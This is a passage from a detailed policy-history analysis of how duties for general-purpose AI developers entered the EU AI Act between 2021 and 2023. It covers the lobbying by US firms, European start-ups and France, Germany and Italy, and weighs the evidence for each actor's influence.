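Many others were making that argument. Several governments had already told the Slovenian presidency that the division of duties along the supply chain might need to be reconsidered. ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, warned in a policy paper that exempting developers would leave small companies with a burden they might lack the technical ability to carry. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, suggested a version of the institute's approach in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. The Future of Life Institute cited both in its own paper and added that the developers were mainly American, while the companies building on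 their systems were often European. That point may have helped persuade the French government, though the French note does not mention it.

Any record of who changed French officials' minds is most likely in what governments sent them that winter. A Council table dated 11 February 2022 collects comments from 21 governments on Articles 30 to 85, including Article 52a. A comment that asked for duties on developers in an outside group's distinctive words would come close to a smoking gun. Without something like that, the Future of Life Institute's claim to have influenced the French text passes only a hoop test, because the institute had raised general-purpose systems in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) by March 2022, before the text changed in May.

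### GPT-3, image generators and ChatGPT

Lawmakers may simply have reacted to the technology. Council officials certainly knew of it by late 2021, since the Slovenian text mentions "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images. But GPT-3 is a weak explanation by itself, because OpenAI released it almost a year before the Commission published a proposal that barely dealt with such models. It probably served mainly as an example for critics.

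The image generators that became famous during 2022 are unlikely to have prompted the French articles, although the Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* connects the debate in Brussels with DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, only five weeks before the French note, and the public first saw Imagen and Stable Diffusion after it. These systems could have strengthened support for the articles later in the year.

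ChatGPT cannot explain how general-purpose AI got into the Act, because the work had begun before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. By then the Council had been working on the subject for a year, and its drafts had included duties for developers for six months. Ten civil society organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, had also called for such duties in October 2022, in a letter that the Future of Life Institute published (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI in the scope*, 2022).

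But the duties that existed before ChatGPT were weak. In its general approach of December 2022, the Council kept the principle that developers should meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, but left the details to an implementing act, a more technical measure adopted after the law itself. Kutterer explains that this avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. The rules still covered only high-risk uses, and a developer could opt out by excluding those uses.

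Parliament's position of June 2023 was much stricter. It required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. These duties applied whether or not a model was put to a high-risk use. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the difference. It had more than 100 million users by January 2023, while Parliament was still drafting. Uuk accepts that the urgency ChatGPT created shaped Parliament's text. His concession is more credible because he was arguing against the view that ChatGPT had caught the EU unprepared.

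### The AI Now brief

People outside the safety organisations also pressed Parliament that spring. In April 2023, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three co-authors published a policy brief arguing that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it, according to MediaWell.

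They worried about corporate power and harm from products already on sale. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, Kak accused industry of trying to "stave off regulation" and called for classifying general-purpose models as high-risk. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, cited Gebru's warning against being "distracted by hype" and expected ChatGPT and Google's Bard to be used in healthcare and banking.

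The Future of Life Institute's argument overlapped with this one. Its May 2022 paper also dwelt on existing harms, including anti-Muslim bias and the leaking of personal data, and on costs to small businesses. A member of Parliament could support duties for developers without believing any forecast about future AI, so it is hard to credit the result to the people who believed such forecasts.

The brief probably came too late to be the source of Parliament's new duties, because a draft dated 14 April, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), already included risk management and testing of foundation models by "competent evaluators". The signatories may have helped to keep such duties in the text, but Parliament did not give general-purpose models the high-risk label that Kak wanted.

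### Early, but probably not decisive

The Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge group made early submissions that may have helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda, but nothing on record connects those submissions to the Slovenian article, which went against them. They are more likely to have influenced the French text. But even without the institute, ALLAI, Voss and several governments would still have been complaining about how the Act divided responsibility, and France could easily have written similar articles.

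ChatGPT was released too late to be the origin of the rules, but it probably affected their final strength more than any earlier intervention. Without it, the Act would probably still have had some duties for developers of general-purpose systems, but these would have been limited to high-risk uses and easy to avoid, and Parliament would probably have had little reason to go further. The early work may have mattered most after ChatGPT's release, because lawmakers in a hurry already had a definition, draft articles and access to people who had been thinking about the problem for more than a year. Confirming this would require tracing particular duties in Parliament's drafts of early 2023 back to those people.

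## Whether US companies kept general-purpose AI out of the high-risk category

The French articles of May 2022 had nearly the same effect on large language models as a high-risk classification, although they did not call general-purpose AI systems high-risk. Over the next six months, US technology companies, their trade associations and the US government asked the EU to drop or narrow these articles. In December the Council postponed the duties in these articles, and the following June Parliament declined to classify general-purpose models as high-risk. Campaigners have described both decisions as wins for the companies.

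### What the companies and the US government asked for

Google sponsored a Politico conference in April 2022, before France had circulated anything. According to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation for Corporate Europe Observatory, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued there that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. She argued that the company that adapted a model to a task such as hiring should have to comply instead.

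When the French text appeared, Google told the Commission that it "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". In a follow-up paper on 11 July, Google called such systems "purpose neutral" and so not high-risk in themselves, according to Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*. Google also wrote that developers would find some of the requirements, including those on data governance and transparency, "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

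OpenAI was less specific at first. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the company's first such meeting, and said they were worried that more systems would count as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes an official as saying that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper that proposed replacement wording for several clauses.

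On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations issued a joint statement urging the EU to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI" (BSA, 2022). They said the proposals would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI. BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft created, led the effort.

The ten signatures are weaker evidence of broad opposition than they look. One signatory, Allied for Startups, counts Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among its sponsors, although it says it forms its positions with its start-up members. The head of a rival body, the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that big technology companies had asked some of the small firms in its network to sign. The Alliance advised them not to, because exempting the developers would leave small firms with the compliance work.

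The US government then sent a non-paper, an informal position paper, to the Commission and some national capitals. Schyns dates it to September 2022, but Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) says the document is dated October. October is more likely, because the paper responds to revisions the Czech presidency made in September. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quoted it on 24 October.

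The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) asked the Council to separate the responsibilities of a general-purpose AI system's original maker from those of companies that use the system to build high-risk AI. It also asked the Council to reconsider Articles 4a and 4b, which contained the developers' duties. It said that meeting the risk-management rules would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible" because a developer may not know how customers use its system. Much of the paper is about other matters, such as police cooperation, source code and technical standards.

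The non-paper also recommended deleting Articles 4b(5) and 4c if they forced developers to reveal trade secrets. In the French text, Article 4c let developers opt out of the duties if they excluded high-risk uses. Deleting it would have removed their easiest way to avoid the duties, so the US officials had probably misread the clause.

In November, Microsoft and its co-signatories told the Czech presidency in an industry letter that general-purpose AI did not need its own section in the Act, Schyns reports. They argued that a developer could not meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what its tool was for.

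### The postponement of December 2022

The Council's general approach kept the section on general-purpose AI but left the details to an implementing act. According to the European Commission's *Council of EU*, a summary of the text, the Commission would first have to hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment. It would also have to consider technical feasibility, the supply chain and changes in the market. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more.

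An implementing act also gives governments a second chance to influence the rules, because a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft. A government that disliked the duties could accept them in principle in December and argue about their content later.

| Request | Who made it | General approach |
|---|---|---|
| Leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, or delete the section on it | BSA and nine other associations; Microsoft and its co-signatories | Section kept |
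| Do not give developers high-risk duties merely because high-risk use is possible | Google; US government | Principle of duties kept, details postponed |
| Reword the opt-out to favour developers that look for misuse | OpenAI | Opt-out kept |

The companies therefore got a delay, although none of these documents contained a request for one. The instruction to consider technical feasibility and the supply chain echoes their arguments, but officials drafting a compromise on a new technology might well have included it anyway.

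Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the web page for Schyns's report, says the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The report itself says only that the lobbying "certainly appears" to have succeeded, and adds that secrecy in the Council makes it hard to establish how it worked.

The main rival explanation is that governments disagreed and put off settling the question. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives this explanation, and Council minutes that Schyns obtained support it. When national officials discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, four days after France circulated it, some welcomed the new articles and others said general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". Google's paper came eight weeks after that discussion and OpenAI's four months after, so neither paper can have caused the split.

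Earlier US lobbying might have kept general-purpose AI out of the high-risk category. The US government had sent EU lawmakers similar comments in March 2022, Euractiv reports, and Facebook had told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act. Some ministries may therefore have heard the companies' case before they saw the French text. But the companies were defending the logic of the Commission's original proposal, so the ministries could also have heard the case from the Commission. It had told the Council that the Act needed no definition of general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

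One document fits the lobbying explanation better. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), dated 17 June, lists the four main open issues on which the incoming Czech presidency wanted governments' guidance: the definition of AI, the high-risk list, enforcement and national security. General-purpose AI is not among them, even though governments had argued about it a month before. Perhaps the dispute grew during the autumn, as the lobbying did. Or perhaps the presidency wanted to give governments more time with a text that was only weeks old.

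The Czech presidency circulated its fourth compromise draft on 19 October, for discussion on 25 October and possible approval by ambassadors in mid-November, according to PYMNTS's *EU Council Nears Common Position on AI Act* (2022). IAPP's *Council of the European Union nears final AI Act text* (2022) mentions an implementing act in this draft but does not give its subject. If that was the implementing act on general-purpose AI, the November letter came too late to prompt it.

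Disagreement among governments explains the delay better than lobbying does. The split appeared within days of the French text, and governments that could not agree would be expected to postpone a decision. Lobbying probably encouraged the reluctant governments to hold out, but the surviving records come mostly from the Commission and contain little about what companies told ministries. The US government's influence seems limited. In December 2022, the EU and US still acknowledged in a joint roadmap that they might differ on who should be responsible for assessing risk.

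### When OpenAI sent its white paper

Perrigo reported in TIME in June 2023 that several amendments OpenAI had proposed later appeared in Parliament's text. According to the article, OpenAI sent its white paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. But Wang's (王) 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (English title), says OpenAI submitted the paper in May 2023 and cites a Commission register entry dated 2 May.

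Parliament's negotiators already had a draft with duties for foundation models on 14 April 2023. A paper sent in May could not have prompted their change of approach, so it would fail the hoop test.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had provided its comments in September 2022, at the request of EU policymakers. The content of the comments fits that date better than the Commission register stamp of 11 May 2023 on the copy that TIME published. OpenAI discusses the French text of June 2022 as the current proposal, and the newest document it cites is a Czech draft of 15 July 2022. It lists GPT-3, DALL·E and Codex among its systems but not ChatGPT, which would be a strange omission in May 2023. It also does not mention the general approach, which the Council had adopted five months before the stamp date.

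The white paper almost certainly dates from September 2022. The Commission probably registered copies in May 2023 while handling requests for documents, which would also explain the two register dates. Wang, who treats the paper as part of the spring 2023 lobbying push, therefore dates it about eight months too late.

### Which of OpenAI's proposals reached Parliament's text

The white paper made four main requests:

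| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 | Who else supported the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the opt-out for developers that exclude high-risk uses, regularly assess misuse and act on it | Opt-out deleted | France had created the opt-out |
| Drop a clause making some generative AI high-risk, and rely on labelling duties | Clause dropped, labelling duties included | Right-of-centre members and US business opposed broad high-risk status |
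| Allow safety fixes without a new conformity assessment | No match reported | None reported |
| Count education and hiring tools as high-risk only if they materially affect people's opportunities | Exemption reported for tools that merely help humans decide | Some governments wanted a narrower high-risk list by June 2022 |

The French text denied the opt-out to any developer with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting developers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection was fair, but OpenAI's version would have let developers avoid the duties largely by relying on their own safeguards. According to Wang, Parliament removed the opt-out.

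In April 2022 Parliament's two lead committees proposed adding entry 8a to the list of high-risk uses. It covered text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", as well as realistic fake audio and video of people. OpenAI argued that the entry could make GPT-3 and DALL·E high-risk by default. It wanted lawmakers to rely instead on Article 52, which already required companies to disclose AI-generated content in some cases.

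Parliament dropped the entry, and its final text required developers of generative models to disclose that content came from AI. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Parliament's text closely matches OpenAI's request on this point, but the white paper did not have a quick effect. In February 2023, five months after OpenAI sent it, Parliament was still moving towards a high-risk label for generative systems, Schyns reports. In March, the rapporteurs proposed labelling systems like ChatGPT high-risk.

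The retreat came between March and June, after a burst of lobbying by OpenAI and others. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had shown her ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility". Microsoft staff urged her to support voluntary commitments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) also wrote to US officials, opposing high-risk requirements for all general-purpose systems.

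But Parliament's party groups had taken positions long before. In amendments tabled by June 2022, the Greens and the Left wanted to treat any AI system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party would have added a few more requirements, while the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such. The ECR amendment closely resembles the Slovenian presidency's article of November 2021, so the group could have drawn on that text rather than on a company's proposal.

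Lawmakers would therefore probably have agreed on a compromise that left out the high-risk label even without OpenAI's involvement. The label also fitted badly into a law that classifies AI by its use.

The draft Act required a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, unless the provider had reason to expect harm from them. Under its proposal, if harm appeared later, the provider would have to undo the change and have it assessed. Perrigo describes this request but does not report that Parliament granted it.

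OpenAI said the high-risk list for education and hiring might catch harmless uses, such as drafting a job description that a person then edits. It suggested replacing broad phrases like "recruitment or selection" with "make decisions regarding the suitability" of applicants. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

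OpenAI may have added support for this idea, but it did not introduce it. The Czech options paper of June 2022 had already offered governments a similar distinction. Under one of its options, a listed system that made a fully automated decision would always be high-risk, while one that only gave a human information would be high-risk only if its output could lead to significant harm. The Council of the EU based the paper on comments from governments, some of which had complained that the list was too broad. By the autumn the Czech text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory", a phrase the U.S. Government discussed in its non-paper.

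Only the request on generative AI could plausibly have influenced Parliament. But the white paper's only known recipients were the Commission and the Council, not the members who wrote the clause. OpenAI's meetings with members in March 2023 are a more likely source of influence, but no minutes are public.

### What Article 28b required

Parliament dropped the high-risk label but replaced it with Article 28b, a set of duties for anyone who put a foundation model on the market. Before doing so, the developer had to:

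- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had dealt with foreseeable risks, from harm to people's health to damage to democracy
- involve independent experts and document any risks it could not reduce
- train the model only on datasets that met data-governance standards
- write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own duties.

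Parliament also wanted developers to report their models' environmental impact. It added duties for developers of generative models to disclose AI-generated content, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

A developer could no longer avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. The duties also went beyond what companies were already doing. A Stanford University study, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that developers largely failed to meet the proposed requirements and rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing and deployment.

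The companies had spent a year arguing that duties belonged with the firms applying a model. In February 2023, Schyns thought Parliament might follow the Council and postpone the issue, but four months later Parliament put substantial duties on the developers. This is strong evidence that the companies had not captured Parliament. Gstrein and colleagues note that ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise, and this surprise probably made further delay hard to defend.

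Parliament's text was still narrower than some campaigners wanted. Chander complained that it covered general-purpose systems only "to a limited extent", because the main duties applied to foundation models and not to every general-purpose system.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried public pressure shortly before Parliament's vote. On 24 May 2023 he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and van Sparrentak said lawmakers should not let American companies blackmail them. Altman withdrew the remark two days later. Parliament adopted its position, including Article 28b, on 14 June.

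The threat failed, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI's influence. The duties had been in Parliament's drafts since at least April, and the full Parliament rarely overturns what its committees have agreed. By May, a public threat was less likely to change the text than private meetings had been in March.

Later requests from Microsoft and the US government suggest that both expected Article 28b to have a practical effect. During the trilogue, Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" but asked negotiators to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt models not placed on the market. In August 2023, the US government sent another non-paper, suggesting that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

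### High-risk status and regulation are separate questions

Neither Parliament's text nor the final Act treats general-purpose models as high-risk merely because they are general-purpose. US companies asked for this early and repeatedly, and they probably contributed to Parliament's retreat in spring 2023. But the Commission had started from that position, several governments shared it, and three of Parliament's party groups had tabled amendments along those lines before OpenAI wrote its white paper. Parliament would probably have reached a similar result without the companies, though perhaps with a high-risk label for some generative systems.

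The broader claim that the companies kept their models out of regulation is false. Negotiators later weakened Article 28b, but the final law still has duties specific to general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that these duties apply to US companies that want to operate in the EU. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its models' training content and cites Article 53(1)(d) of the Act as the reason. It would have no such obligation if the EU had kept general-purpose AI out of the Act, as BSA and its partners asked in September 2022.

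## What Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments changed in late 2023

When the trilogue began in June 2023, Parliament wanted the binding duties in Article 28b, while the Council planned to set rules later through an implementing act. Over the following months, two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, lobbied against the rules, and France, Germany and Italy asked that models face no binding rules. By December, Parliament and the Council had agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, but for most models these were much lighter than Parliament had wanted.

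### The open letter and Mistral's former minister

On 30 June, two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 business leaders published an open letter against the draft. Shin (2023) reports in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* that the signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist and the chief executives of Renault and Siemens. They objected mainly to Parliament's position, according to Krempl and Hahn in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. The Decoder's *More than 150 European companies say EU AI Act is a bad idea* (2023) explains that, instead of rigid compliance rules, they wanted a regulatory body of industry experts to monitor how the law worked.

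Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) names three people who initiated the letter: the chair of Airbus, a partner in a venture capital fund, and Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral AI, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary hearing.

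When the letter came out, Mistral was two months old and had about 20 employees. Its representatives soon met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. Over the summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels, with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. O and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also sat on the French prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside people from Meta and Google. The Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised his role.

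In May 2026 a member of the inquiry suggested to O that his views had shifted when he moved from government to Mistral, and he replied under oath that they had not changed "one iota". The Observatory quotes him as saying in 2022 that "we need more regulation", but that remark was too general to disprove his claim. His dates are harder to accept, because he told the inquiry that the provisions he objects to entered the Act in September 2023, yet in June of that year he had already helped to organise a letter against Parliament's rules on foundation models. He may have meant only the stricter tier for models trained with a lot of computing power, which he still opposes.

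### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

The Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained lobby papers in which the company argued for regulating the applications of AI models rather than the models themselves.

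In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025), Aleph Alpha declared spending of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and about a third of one full-time post. That was too little for the company to stand out in a ranking of lobbyists by budget.

On 30 October ministers from France, Germany and Italy met in Rome, with industry representatives present, to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

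### The talks break down

On 24 October, the trilogue negotiators came close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter rules for the most capable foundation models, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that, for those models, Parliament and the Spanish presidency had in mind red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before release and outside audits afterwards.

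On 9 November some national officials in the Council's telecommunications working party objected to any regulation of foundation models (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). Table.Media reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting the next day because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that as he left he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance. Five days later he put it at 50%.

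France, Germany and Italy, the objecting governments, needed only one more government to block the Act. The Council adopts a law by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three represent nearly half of that population. By 21 November, Table.Media considered it foreseeable that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority.

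### The three-government paper

The three governments had set out their position in a joint paper, which Reuters and Euractiv obtained that weekend. According to Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". The governments argued that the risks come from applying AI systems and that the Act should regulate applications, not "the technology as such".

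Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv (2023) reports that they could be introduced only after systematic breaches of the codes and an impact assessment.

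It is unclear how mandatory the rules would have been. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes them as voluntary but binding on companies that sign up, which would have let a company avoid them by not signing.

Parliament rejected the paper at once. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv. The Spanish presidency thanked the three governments for their contribution, kept looking for a compromise, and called another meeting of national officials for 23 November (Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*).

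### The counter-campaign

Safety researchers and civil society groups attacked the paper within days. In the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the institute made three arguments:

- **Models are products.** Companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them. A flaw in one model spreads to everything built on it.
- **Codes are hard to enforce.** The Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation.
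- **Data sheets add little.** Google researchers introduced them in 2019 as "model cards", and developers already use them widely. They rely on the developer's own assessment.

The institute also responded to the comparison of AI to a hammer, which nobody regulates because its design cannot prevent misuse. O was still comparing the two at his 2026 hearing. The comparison fails for language models because developers can and do train them to refuse dangerous requests.

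On 28 November a group of AI experts told the German government in a letter that a weakened or failed Act would be seen as "a historic failure", Verfassungsblog reports. On the same day the Spanish presidency sent the governments' ambassadors a compromise that already contained binding duties. The letter cannot have caused that draft, though it could have made the German government more willing to accept it. Parliament did not need persuading, because it had rejected the paper more than a week before.

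In July 2023 the institute had asked negotiators to keep Article 28b, extend it to all general-purpose systems, and add outside assessment, "know your customer" checks on the companies using a model, and an AI Office (Brakel and Uuk 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). Only the AI Office appears in the November compromise, and Parliament's negotiators also wanted central enforcement.

The definition of foundation models is more suggestive of the institute's influence. Brakel and Uuk had warned against defining them by their training on "broad data at scale", as Parliament did, because future developers might train models in simulated environments instead. The November text covers a model "including when" its developer trained it on large amounts of data, which makes such training an example rather than a condition. That is what the institute wanted, and the phrase survives in the final Act. But the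 presidency said it was aiming for a technology-neutral text. That aim is enough to explain the change, so the match is only weak evidence of influence.

Even O credits the campaigners. He told the inquiry that the Commission "woke up" and rushed to regulate large models after "Elon Musk's letter". He almost certainly meant the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. O has no reason to flatter the institute, but he has an interest in describing the rules as a product of panic. Parliament, which wrote the first strict duties, was already working on them when the letter appeared.

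### What happened to each duty

The compromise is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note in which the presidency asked the ambassadors for a new negotiating mandate. The presidency admitted in the note that the text contained "only very limited obligations". IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators settled provisional terms on general-purpose AI early on the first night of the December trilogue but spent much longer on police use of AI. The table's December column is based on what Parliament and the Commission announced on 9 December, before officials had finished the wording.

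| Duty | Article 28b, June 2023 | Council mandate, 28 November 2023 | December agreement | Final Articles 53 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | All models, with independent experts | All models | Systemic risk tier, with adversarial testing | Systemic risk tier, with adversarial testing |
| Assess and reduce risks | All models | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier |
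| Cybersecurity | All models | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier |
| Report serious incidents | No | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier | Systemic risk tier |
| Govern the quality of training data | All models | No | No | No |
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models | All models, with an open-source exception |
| Copyright | Generative models: summary of protected training material | All models: copyright policy and summary of training content | All models: copyright compliance and summary | All models: copyright policy and summary |
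| Mark AI-generated content | Generative models | All generative models | Providers of AI systems | Moved to Article 50, for providers of AI systems |
| Energy use | All models | Possible topic for the codes | Systemic risk tier | All models, within the documentation |
| Codes of practice | No | One way to show compliance | One way to show compliance, until standards exist | One way to show compliance, until standards exist |

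The revised text dropped Parliament's rules on training data and its requirements to involve independent experts and to design generative models not to produce illegal content. It kept the requirements for documentation and a training summary, and added reporting of serious incidents.

The November text required every developer to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". Almost the same words are now in Article 55, which covers only the systemic risk tier. The November text also required every developer to document its evaluation strategy and any adversarial testing in detail, but the final Act requires this only of developers in that tier.

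Another duty in the November text is missing from the final law. If a general-purpose system could be used directly for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have had to meet adapted high-risk requirements, which the Commission would set later. This duty was what remained of the French articles of 2022. Under the final Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes responsible for it, much as Google had asked in 2022.

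The last round of negotiation strengthened parts of the text while weakening others. The November draft covered systemic risks from selling or using a model, and the final Act adds risks from developing it. The Act also requires adversarial testing for models in the top tier. Under the November draft, developers who stayed outside an approved code could point to "self- or co-regulatory instruments". The final law dropped that phrase, so these developers have to satisfy the Commission that their alternative is adequate.

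### Whether the start-ups turned their governments

The case for company influence is strongest in France. IAPP reports that French officials argued the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, which was founded only in April 2023. But a government that wants a national AI champion may defend one without being asked. Crediting Mistral's lobbying, and not just its existence, would require some sign that French officials acted on something the company told them.

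The nearest thing to such a sign is a remark by Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another French AI company. After a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended, Polu wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. The Observatory treats this as evidence that the dinner influenced France's position on the Act. The remark shows that Macron was listening to start-ups, but Polu did not mention the Act, and the announcement could have been about funding.

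France may also have changed its mind less than it seems. The French articles of May 2022, which date from O's time in government, exempted small and medium-sized firms, but Article 28b did not. Mistral would probably have been exempt from the French duties but subject to Parliament's, so France had grounds to object to Article 28b even if it still supported its earlier text.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha and the government made much the same argument, that the Act should regulate applications rather than models. This is weak evidence that the company influenced the government, because the Commission had built the original Act on that idea and US companies had been repeating it since 2022. The German economy ministry was also looking for a role in AI before Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings began. An internal memo of April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because of the media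 coverage. The meetings probably strengthened a view that German ministers already found attractive.

Italy signed the same paper, although neither start-up was Italian and the accounts of the lobbying describe no comparable Italian company. At least Italy's signature must therefore have another explanation, perhaps industrial policy or a wish to side with France and Germany.

Wang argues that the start-ups succeeded because they had exclusive channels to their governments, credible technical information and an appeal to European sovereignty. The exclusive channels and the appeal to sovereignty fit the record well. Mistral probably influenced how hard France fought, and Aleph Alpha may have done the same in Germany on a smaller scale.

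### Whether the governments turned the text

The three governments did not get their main demand, which was to have no binding duties on models. Ten days after their paper became public, the presidency proposed binding duties for all models. The governments also failed to make the Act focus only on applications.

The three governments had more success on the means of compliance. Article 28b did not provide for codes, but the November text let a developer meet every duty on models by following an approved code. The paper's influence also shows in a footnote to the documentation duty, which contains an instruction to add a recital on "the possibility to use model cards", the kind of data sheet that the governments had proposed. They had also asked for a conditional sanctions regime, but the Act only delays sanctions. The Commission can fine model developers from August 2026, a year after their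 duties began.

However, the idea for the codes may have come from elsewhere. The G7 countries had published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October. Euractiv reported that the Commission circulated its own compromise on 19 November, with a tiered approach and codes of practice, just as the three-government paper was becoming public. The wording also suggests that the codes came from EU officials. Under the November article on codes, the Commission is to "take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", a phrase from the rules on codes in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Officials probably adapted a tool they already had because the three governments could accept it.

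Time pressure had a similar effect. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and its co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache told IAPP in mid-November that "we look at the sixth of December as the last date". Before the three-government paper became public, his colleague Brando Benifei was already suggesting that negotiators leave some details for an AI Office to work out. Zenner later told Sickinghe in an interview in *AI Act in progress* that negotiators had not agreed on a common approach to labelling AI-generated content and had lacked the time to discuss the training summaries in depth. They left both to codes and templates.

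The deadline also limited what the governments could win. Parliament would not accept a law without rules on foundation models, and if the talks had collapsed, France, Germany and Italy would have had to explain why the EU had no AI Act weeks after the US president signed an executive order on the same models.

Without the three governments' pressure, the final Act would probably still have had two tiers, since the negotiators were close to agreeing on them in October. But it might have kept outside audits for the most capable models and relied less on codes. The pressure may also explain why evaluation became a duty for the top tier only, which spared companies the size of Mistral, though no published draft shows who proposed that change.

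### A defeat for regulation?

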